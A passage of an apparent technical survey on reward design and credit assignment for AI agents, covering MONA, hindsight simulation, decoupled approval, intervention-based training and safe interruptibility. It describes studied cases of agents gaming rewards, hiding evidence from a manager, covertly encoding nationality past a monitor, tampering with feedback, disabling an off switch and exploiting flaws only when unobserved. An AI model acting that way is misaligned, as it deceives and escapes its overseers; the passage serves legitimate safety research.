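To apply this to the bonus of 0.1, let Φ be 0.1 times the number of steps so far. In a 40-step run, the agent earns 3.9 over the first 39 steps and loses 3.9 on the last. In a 20-step run, it earns 1.9 and then loses 1.9. The bonus totals zero in both runs, so the agent no longer gains anything by adding unnecessary steps.

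A more useful potential measures progress. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) builds one for coding agents from the number of problems that programming tools report, the safety of a planned edit, and the certainty that the agent's tools have found the right code. An agent that introduces an error and then fixes it gains nothing overall. The reward also includes a penalty for failed tool calls that is not a change in potential, and Zhang acknowledges that this penalty may change which policy is best.

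*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly extends the guarantee to PRMs in general. Scores for the correctness of each step are not changes in potential, and they don't cancel. A PRM that predicts the chance of success can supply a potential if the trainer rewards the change in its prediction and subtracts the remaining potential at the end. Each step's credit must also include all later rewards. In the video-editing experiments, a turn's process credit depended only on its own score, so later rewards could not cancel it.

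Shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward. If deleting incomplete rows is the best way to avoid complaints, it remains the best way after shaping, and the extra rewards can only help the agent find it sooner.

### Scoring a run by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute most of the gaming they saw to summing step scores. Their PRM gave high scores to planning and low scores to flawed calculations, so a model trained on the sum learned to plan without solving the problem. They instead find the lowest-scoring step, give its score to that step and every step before it, and give later steps zero.

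Suppose a PRM gives each sound step of the sales report +0.1, the wrong file −0.8 and the deletion −0.5. Before the trainer subtracts any baseline, the returns are:

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Worst-step return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Opened the folder | +0.1 | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| 6: Picked the wrong file | −0.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| 22: Deleted incomplete rows | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 39: Added page numbers | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

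The run's step scores sum to 2.5, which is more than a faultless 20-step run would earn. Its worst-step score stays at −0.8 however many sensible steps the agent adds. But worst-step scoring assigns no blame to the deletion, even though the PRM flagged it. Training can discourage the deletion only once the agent stops picking the wrong file and the deletion becomes the worst step.

In mathematics, training on summed step scores collapsed almost immediately. Training on the worst step's score matched training on checked answers with 30% as many updates, and adding checked answers for a tenth of the data produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% accuracy on five benchmarks. Models still gamed the scores by shrinking their solutions to a single step or none, and Cheng and colleagues had to change how they calculated the baseline to prevent this.

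Adding up turn scores can't fully explain why agents game them, because the video-editing agent did so even though its trainer never summed the scores. The agent could still raise each turn's score by looking thorough to the judge.

### When each kind of supervision works better

Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels show exactly where mistakes occur and reward reasoning that people endorse, which makes the reasoning easier to check. Uesato and colleagues add that step labels can remove a reason to manipulate people. If a user judges each action when the agent takes it, and later ratings don't affect that action's reward, the agent gains nothing by influencing those ratings. MONA, a method that limits how far back credit can be assigned, builds on a similar idea.

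This protection depends on how the trainer gets the labels. If the labels come from sampled endings, they depend on the final result, so an action that misleads the manager into accepting the report would get a high score. Process supervision that uses these labels therefore rewards the same things as outcome supervision.

The case for outcome supervision is strongest when a program can verify the result. A PRM is a trained model with flaws, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents trained directly on its scores can exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the same point about rewarding steps that merely look plausible. A program that recalculates every euro figure is much harder to exploit. But outcome supervision has no advantage when the check is a manager glancing at the totals, because the manager is easy to fool.

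Outcome supervision also lets an agent find methods that people would not have approved. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a trainer can reward low power use and small area without knowing how to design a good layout. A person labelling the steps might reject an unfamiliar design that works better. For a chip, those measurements cover most of what matters. In office work, an unfamiliar method may be a clever shortcut or an unauthorised deletion, and the finished report may look the same in either case.

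Their general rule is to use outcome feedback when success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. With a delayed correction, completeness is harder to achieve than reliability, because the manager complains only about what they noticed. For the sales report, a trainer could reward the result with a program that checks the euro figures and add a separate penalty for deleting anything without permission. That penalty should not be a change in potential, since it is meant to change which policy is best.

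## Limiting how far back credit may travel

A penalty for unauthorised deletions works only if the trainer has thought of deletions. The agent may find some other way to keep the manager from complaining, and any method that passes the manager's verdict back to earlier steps will reinforce that behaviour. A trainer could instead stop passing rewards back to earlier steps.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each step only for the reward that step earns. To make the agent work towards later steps anyway, an overseer (a person or a model) judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. The trainer adds this judgment to the step's reward.

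### Training each step on its own

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action at step t that maximizes the expected return, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + …, while MONA looks for the action that maximizes

rₜ + approvalₜ

The trainer splits a finished run into one-step runs, adds the overseer's approval of each step to that step's reward, and applies the usual policy-gradient update. In the sales report example, the credit for step 6 depends on what the overseer thinks of the chosen file. The manager's −1 arrives at step 40 and trains only that step. Even there it can do harm, because the agent may learn to word its delivery message so that the manager doesn't look closely.

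Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of thing single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, at least two steps are needed for the high return, and neither is enough alone. Suppose the company's template now prints a row count at the bottom of each report. The agent can remove the count at step 20 and delete the incomplete rows at step 22:

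| What the agent does | Chance of a complaint | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the count and the rows | 25% | −0.25 |
| Removes the count, keeps the rows | 25% | −0.25 |
| Keeps the count, deletes the rows | 60% | −0.60 |
| Removes the count, deletes the rows | 10% | −0.10 |

If the agent takes each of these steps half the time, removing the count has an advantage of +0.125, and then deleting the rows has an advantage of +0.075. Ordinary training therefore reinforces both steps. Under MONA, the overseer sees only that the agent is trying to remove a row count, and has no reason to approve that even without guessing that a deletion will follow.

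Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what each kind of training gives the agent an incentive to control. In their diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and the agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from step 20 through every later state of the files to the manager's verdict. Under MONA, they stop at step 20's immediate result, reward and approval. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by telling the overseer that the template no longer requires a row count.

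### Three experiments

In the main comparison for each experiment, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to be a bad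 programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the starting point rather artificial.

In the second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent got nearly every decision right without setting off the monitor. It described English applicants, whom it was rewarded for rejecting, in a more doubtful tone than otherwise identical Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent did about as well as cash flow alone allows, and changing the nationality made no difference.

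The monitor may not have caused the agent to hide its reasoning. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, the agent still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid with two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. The researchers varied the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards count when training adjusts the current step. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 covers the longest possible run.

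With accurate approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 pushed in one box as intended, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons gave good performance without cheating even when there was a lot of noise. Longer horizons were safe when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. Trainers seldom know how many steps a hack will take, so they have to guess the horizon cautiously.

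In the sales report, a complaint at step 40 reaches step 6 only if the horizon is at least 35. With a horizon of 10, it directly affects only steps 31 to 40. It can still affect earlier steps indirectly by changing how the agent behaves later, which changes the reward that earlier actions receive within their own horizons.

These experiments do not closely resemble office work. The two with language models had only two steps per run, and the third used a toy problem. Farquhar and colleagues also chose tasks in which ordinary training was likely to produce agents that cheat. In a fourth task, they expected two agents bidding in auctions to learn to collude under ordinary training. The agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so the comparison was inconclusive.

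### When approval depends on the result

The most important result for delayed corrections comes from a variation on the loan experiment. The researchers replaced the model that judged the summary with a frozen model that used it to make the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. Training was still myopic, since nothing flowed back from the agent's second step to its first. But the approval brought back multi-step reward hacking. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model picked it up.

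A trainer therefore has to limit what the overseer learns about the results as well as how far rewards travel. This rules out the sampled endings of Math-Shepherd, and also reruns from a restored step, because both score an action by what happened next. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
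| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task after this action | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer can misjudge it |
| A research team or prediction market makes the prediction | They may foresee that a hack will pay and not mention that it is a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result sets the approval | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
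| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Restores most of the ordinary incentives |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second kind. The variation with the frozen model is an example of the fourth.

The manager's complaint belongs in the last row, because the manager judges the finished report. If the trainer traces the complaint to step 6 and gives that step −1, the credit for step 6 again depends on how the manager reacted, whether the trainer found the step by hindsight credit assignment, by a rerun or by reading the log. More accurate methods may make this problem worse, since they can also identify the steps that prevented a complaint. In the example with the row count, a perfect estimate gives the agent +0.125 for hiding the evidence.

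A person could read the log after a complaint and judge step 6 only on what the agent knew at the time. That judgment might not depend on the result, but the decision to read the log does. If the trainer reviews only runs with complaints, the agent can avoid review by preventing complaints. Reviewing some runs at random would reduce its incentive to do so.

### Using the complaint to teach the overseer

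A trainer who doesn't want to waste the complaint can use it to improve the overseer:

1. Train on the current run using only the approval that the overseer gave without knowing the result.
2. When the complaint arrives, find out what the overseer missed.
3. Give the overseer a new instruction, such as to check that the exchange rates and the sales are from the same year.
4. Use the improved overseer to score later runs.

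The complaint never changes the credit for the run that caused it. A person can also check whether the new instruction makes sense before it affects any training.

This is much less safe if the trainer skips the instruction and trains the overseer to predict complaints. The overseer would then approve of the deletions if they keep complaints down, much as the prediction market in the table can predict a hack's success without penalizing the hack. The agent would regain the incentive that MONA removed, one round of training later.

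Written instructions have gaps too. The manager never mentions the missing rows, so no complaint will lead to a rule about them. The overseer also can't learn about mistakes the agent hides, although MONA doesn't reward any single step for hiding them. Farquhar and colleagues kept their overseers fixed during training, so their experiments don't show how well this compromise would work.

The closest test is in Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). Heath first checked the original result using data the MONA researchers had released. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while after MONA with perfect approval it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs. This confirms the published figures but isn't a full repeat of the experiment.

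Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two small models trained on sample runs. One predicted intended behaviour and the other predicted hacking, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence of safety. The models also learned from examples of hacking, which a trainer who relies on the manager's complaints would not have.

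An overseer can still see some of what happens. In a discussion of a blog post also called *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. At step 6, the overseer could then see the file's contents and notice last year's date at the top, which would catch the fault 34 steps before the manager could.

### The case for judging after the consequences

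A serious weakness of judging an action before its results are known is that the agent can influence the evaluator's prediction of them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue instead for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which evaluators give feedback only after seeing simulated consequences.

The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant can see the full product details. In ordinary training, the customer rates the conversation as soon as they decide. In RLHS, before the customer gives a rating, another model simulates what happens after the purchase, including whether the product meets the requirement. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve its rating by raising false hopes.

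For training, Liang and colleagues used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to play the customer and simulate the consequences. They measured the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. With immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter assistant earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. When feedback came after the simulated consequences, the rating was 0.41 and the benefit was +0.18. The benefit was still +0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model ran the simulation.

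They also tested an 8-billion-parameter assistant with 200 people, who rated it once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

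People liked both assistants equally at first, and learned which one had misled them only after seeing the consequences. The evidence on flattery is weaker. In one test, the model changed its answer to suit the user's preferences 68.5% of the time before either kind of training, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback, and 66.7% after RLHS.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery is a single-step hack, which they don't claim MONA prevents. They would address it with better tools to help people judge individual actions. They consider feedback based on consequences risky because it can reward multi-step hacks, as in the loan experiment with the frozen model.

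The two findings are compatible. In the shop, customers saw the consequence they cared about, and the assistant couldn't falsify it. In the loan task, the forbidden use of nationality improved the measured result, so judging the agent by results taught it to use nationality. The sales report is closer to the loan task, because the manager sees the consequences only through a document that the agent wrote, which doesn't show the deleted rows. Feedback after the fact would be safer if the manager also got a row count from a system that the agent couldn't change.

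### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

MONA also leaves the agent free to interfere with the approval. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, offer a partial remedy. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, a, and the overseer scores the second, k. Training then uses only the scored action:

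Δθ = α · score(k) · ∇log π(k | s)

Suppose action a tampers with the scoring system and adds 10 to whatever score comes back. An ordinary approval method would credit a with the extra 10. Here the bonus goes to k, which the agent drew independently, so each action receives it in proportion to how often the agent chooses that action. The average of ∇log π(k | s) over the agent's choices is zero, so the bonus cancels out over many updates.

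Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could alter its own feedback by moving certain blocks:

| Training | Runs with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

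Myopic approval alone removed most of the tampering. The agent no longer went looking for the blocks but still used them when it came across them. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in a way the detector missed.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. If the sales agent writes a note claiming that company policy favours deleting incomplete rows, the note raises the score for deletions in particular, and the bonus no longer cancels. The experiment also used a trained network as the overseer and ran for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score. A trainer also cannot decouple the manager's complaint, because it always concerns the actions the agent took.

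### What MONA costs, and whether it is enough

Approving every step in eight runs of the sales report would require 320 judgments from the manager instead of eight verdicts. Judging each of the five stages would reduce that to 40, but the agent could then do more harm within a single judged step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. Using a model as the judge would save the manager time, but the agent could exploit it, as with any other source of step scores.

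An agent trained with MONA also loses some capability. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. But the method doesn't limit the agent to what people can already do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return an expert would expect after each action, the agent performs at least as well as the expert. An agent can also explain an unfamiliar idea to the overseer before getting its score, but this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer.

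One commenter on the blog post objected that agents would learn to take actions that impress the judge but don't accomplish anything. Shah replied that for agents of modest ability, most errors would correct themselves. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on the wrong link, the next sensible action is to go back, and the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. The reply is less convincing for the deletion at step 22, which might be hard to undo and might still look sensible at every later step.

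A deeper objection is that a capable model may plan ahead even if its training never rewards planning. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs by predicting one word at a time, and they could pick up long-term planning in a similar way. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and offer no guarantee against it. An agent might have goals that differ from its reward and choose a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. A series of steps that each look best to the overseer might also happen to end in a hack. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less likely than finding one through training that searches for it. In the Camera Dropbox experiment, MONA eliminated hacking even in an agent that hacked every time at the start, but that agent was a small network with no plans of its own.

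In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix reward hacking as it appeared. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) weakens the case for that advice. It compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same multi-step tasks with tools. R1-Zero, the one with reinforcement learning after its initial training, hacked substantially more often. But MONA would help only with hacks that depend on several steps, so an agent that can cheat in one step would still have a reason to.

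## When training teaches an agent to avoid correction

Sometimes a person corrects an agent by taking over during the run. Suppose a colleague is watching the agent prepare the sales report, and the agent picks the wrong exchange-rate file at step 6. At step 20 the colleague notices odd totals, stops the agent, loads the right rates and recalculates the euro column. The agent resumes at step 22, deletes the incomplete rows and finishes the report, which the manager accepts.

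A trainer who gives every step +1 for the accepted report would reinforce the choice of the wrong file. The agent could also learn to cause takeovers. If the manager accepts 95% of reports that involve a takeover and 75% of reports overall, a step that guarantees a takeover has an advantage of +0.20.

The trainer could instead give −1 for the takeover and no other reward. That discourages using the wrong file, but it trains the agent to avoid being stopped rather than to prepare a good report. An agent that never started on the euro column would also avoid the penalty.

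### Splitting the run at the takeover

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) divides a rescued run into normal, suboptimal and human segments. In the sales report, these would be steps 1 to 5, 6 to 19, and 20 to 21. If training propagates the reward for success back through the whole run, the suboptimal steps get credit they don't deserve. The method uses a small model of task progress to find where the suboptimal segment begins.

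Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, use a rule that doesn't require finding that point. They apply the final result only to the steps the agent took after the last takeover, and train the agent to imitate the human's steps. The table compares this rule with the two simpler ones:

| Step | What happened | +1 for success | −1 just before the takeover | Result applied only after the takeover |
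|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Agent picked the wrong file | +1 | 0 | No label |
| 19 | Agent's last step before the takeover | +1 | −1 | No label |
| 20–21 | Colleague fixed the euro column | +1 | 0 | Imitated |
| 22 | Agent deleted incomplete rows | +1 | 0 | Success |

Fang and colleagues tested their method on three tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a marker in a soft pouch and zipping it closed. The starting model succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of attempts. Success rose to 60%, 78% and 22% after a first round of training, and eventually to 92%, 88% and 38%. No experiment changed only the rule for takeovers, so we don't know how much of the gain came from it. In the sales report, the rule would remove the undeserved credit for the wrong file but assign no blame for it, and it would still label the deletion a success.

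### What to do with the human's steps

The policy-gradient update assumes that the agent chose each action, but at step 20 the agent proposed one action and the colleague carried out another. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers the same problem for programs that replace unsafe actions. Training on the proposed action suits on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's own choices, while the executed action suits off-policy methods, which can learn from anybody's behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training a critic on the executed action because that action led to the result.

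For a policy gradient, pairing the successful result with the proposed action would reward whatever the agent was about to do when the colleague stopped it. A simple solution is to leave the colleague's steps out of the policy-gradient term and imitate them in a separate one:

loss = −Σ cₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the agent's steps − w · Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the human's steps

The weight w sets how strongly the agent copies the human. It should depend on the quality of the human's actions, which may not be much better than the agent's. In a study reported in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Too much imitation can also distort training. When Fang and colleagues trained on an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections,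 the robot did worse than the starting model on two of the three tasks, because the data overrepresented the situations in which people take over.

The proposed action still matters, because an agent that never learns why somebody blocked an action may keep proposing it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents with a shield, a program that blocks risky actions. Agents that got no feedback about blocked actions failed to learn the safety rules. When the researchers removed the shield, these agents broke the rules more often than agents that had trained without one. Giving agents a reward of −100 for each blocked action improved their learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) warns that the shield has to stay on after training because unsafe actions can remain in the final policy.

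Penalizing a blocked action works best when that action was the mistake. The action the colleague blocked at step 20 may have been harmless, since the mistake happened 14 steps earlier.

### Learning from the decision to intervene

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent using only the timing of interventions. The step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An off-policy algorithm then learns to avoid takeovers. With a discount factor of 0.95, a −1 at step 19 has a weight of 0.51 at step 6.

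The argument for RLIF is that people can often recognise a mistake without knowing the best way to fix it. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that imitates the driver will learn to brake at the last moment, while a car that learns to avoid interventions can learn not to get into that situation.

RLIF therefore assumes that people intervene at the right times, but not that they act well afterwards. In the simulations, the chance of an intervention is

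- β, if Q(s, person's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise

Here Q is the person's estimate of the return after an action, δ is how much worse the agent's action can be before the person objects, and β is close to 1, such as 0.95.

Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with HG-DAgger, which imitates people's corrections. These are the results with the least skilled simulated experts, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

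| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, interventions at random times | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF far outperformed the experts it learned from, but mostly because they intervened at informative times. With a real person supervising a robot arm, it learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time.

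A theorem supports these results. Suppose the person judges the agent against a reference policy, which may be better than the person's own. Under the assumptions above, and provided the person's own policy would not trigger interventions, RLIF's shortfall from the best possible return is at most

min(shortfall of the reference policy, shortfall of the person's policy) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the other two. The corresponding bound for imitation contains only the person's own shortfall, so RLIF's bound is at least as good.

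The simulated experts decided when to intervene using value functions trained on the real task. Results got worse when Luo and colleagues made those value functions less accurate.

### When avoiding takeovers leaves out the task

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a case in which interventions cover only part of a task. A simulated spacecraft has to land, and an overseer stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and with RLIF it learned to stay away.

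Pronovost and colleagues analyse the set of policies that cause the fewest interventions. The set contains only the best policy if the overseer steps in at every departure from the best action, but it contains many policies if the overseer objects to just one bad action. The interventions are informative if all the policies in the set earn similar true returns. If the overseer is a colleague who checks only euro figures, the set includes both agents that delete incomplete rows and agents that ask before deleting them. RLIF does not favour one over the other.

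Their alternative, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, and maximizes the average of

Σₜ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

Here φ is the chance of an intervention, and the KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. With this formula, the spacecraft learned to land. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under the formula causes no more interventions than π₀, and fewer unless π₀ already caused as few as possible. Where the interventions give no guidance, the agent keeps behaving as π₀ did. That helps if π₀ was trying to land, but if π₀ deletes incomplete rows, RIFT will preserve that too.

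Other recent methods limit the influence of the takeover signal. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalizes a few steps before each takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. It does this for only the first few takeovers in a run so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a robot hand to choose actions with a low predicted chance of a takeover, but keeps that prediction out of the reward, where it would also change the estimated values of earlier steps.

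### Why some algorithms ignore overrides

An intervention can change what an agent learns even if the trainer gives no penalty for it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If each job is a separate run, working outside earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

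Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general account of this problem. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of situations, actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, rewards and a discount. They add a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action a takes place in situation s when the agent has policy π. Without an overseer, this is just π(a | s). It can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe an overseer who checks how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

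They compare four learning objectives that lead to the same best policy when nobody overrides the agent. Three of them estimate the return Q after an action:

Q(s, a) = reward + γ · value of the next situation

The difference is in how they value the next situation:

| Objective | Value of the next situation | Estimated return from going outside |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q of the best available action | 1 |
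| Virtual Sarsa | Average Q of the actions the agent would choose | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Average Q of the actions that take place, including overrides | 0.5 |
| Direct reward maximization | None, because it compares whole policies by their total reward | 0.5 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa treat the shutdown as a separate action with a return of 0. The shutdown has no effect on the estimated return from carrying a box, so the robot still goes outside. Both algorithms learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

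Empirical Sarsa includes future overrides in its estimates, so it learns to avoid situations where they are likely. It doesn't adjust the current action to prevent an override, because Q(s, a) already assumes action a takes place. Under direct reward maximization, by contrast, any change to the policy that raises the total reward counts as an improvement, including one that only makes the policy look better to the overseer.

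Orseau and Armstrong had already proved part of this. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property, but Sarsa doesn't unless its update uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. The proof assumes a finite environment in which the agent keeps trying every action. Some interruptions must also fail to take effect, though the chance of this can shrink towards zero. Langlois and Everitt extended the result to overrides that depend on the whole policy.

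### What the agents did in tests

In Langlois and Everitt's first experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real. Doing it honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw adds one point in either place. Before the agent does the real task, an overseer checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In 10% of runs, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

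| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the overseer aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the overseer aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the overseer aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

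The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% rate. An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy, which maximizes reward directly, learned to behave well only where the overseer was checking. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the overseer can easily see their attempts to exploit the flaw.

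The other two experiments used small grids. In one, an overseer could stop the agent from reaching its goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which random actions replaced its own 90% of the time.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
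| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm got one of these wrong. An agent that ignores overrides also ignores anything else that changes its actions, including damage to itself. For example, if the sales agent ignored all changes to its actions, it would install a plug-in that saves a little time but then garbles most of its commands.

A developer can avoid this trade-off by recording the garbling as the environment's response to the agent's command, so that it affects the estimated return, and recording the colleague's takeover as an action imposed on the agent. This works only if the change depends on what the agent chooses in that situation, and not on its policy elsewhere.

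### Where language-model agents probably fit

Developers usually train language-model agents with policy gradients over whole runs, which neither analysis fully covers. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether developers can easily make such methods safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE on one small problem. It behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work. The rest of this subsection is therefore an inference from the update formulas.

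REINFORCE and GRPO credit each step with the result of the whole run, including the effects of any override. If overridden runs earn less, an earlier step that makes an override less likely gets a positive advantage, whether it prevented a mistake or only escaped the human's attention. This is similar to empirical Sarsa.

If the trainer also records the agent's proposed action and treats the override as the environment's response, the update follows the gradient of total reward. The agent then has an incentive to choose a current action that gets past the overseer, as it would if it were trained to maximize reward directly. It would probably not learn the policy that the evolution strategy found, which is to work honestly only in the simulation, because the honest action and its benefit occur in different runs.

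One remedy, based on an idea from Q-learning, is for the trainer to end the agent's run at step 19 and fill in the return the agent would have earned if nobody had stepped in. With the complaint reward used earlier, the wrong file gets the same advantage of −0.70 as it would without the takeover, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding the colleague. But the trainer needs a good estimate of the uninterrupted return.

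### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Even when nobody intervenes, an agent can earn reward by changing what people see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse training on feedback from a person who sees only part of a run. The person forms a belief about what happened and judges the run by its expected return under that belief. Training therefore maximizes how good a run looks, G_obs, instead of its true return, G.

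Suppose some sales records are incomplete. The agent can mark the gaps, which has a true return of 0.5, or delete the rows, which has a true return of −1. A report on complete data has a return of 1. A manager who sees a tidy table thinks there is a probability p that the agent deleted rows, so

G_obs(tidy table) = (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−1) = 1 − 2p

If p is 0.1, the tidy table appears to be worth 0.8, more than the honest report's 0.5. Training favours the deletion whenever p is below 0.25. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better because people overestimate its work more than they would if it followed the best policy.

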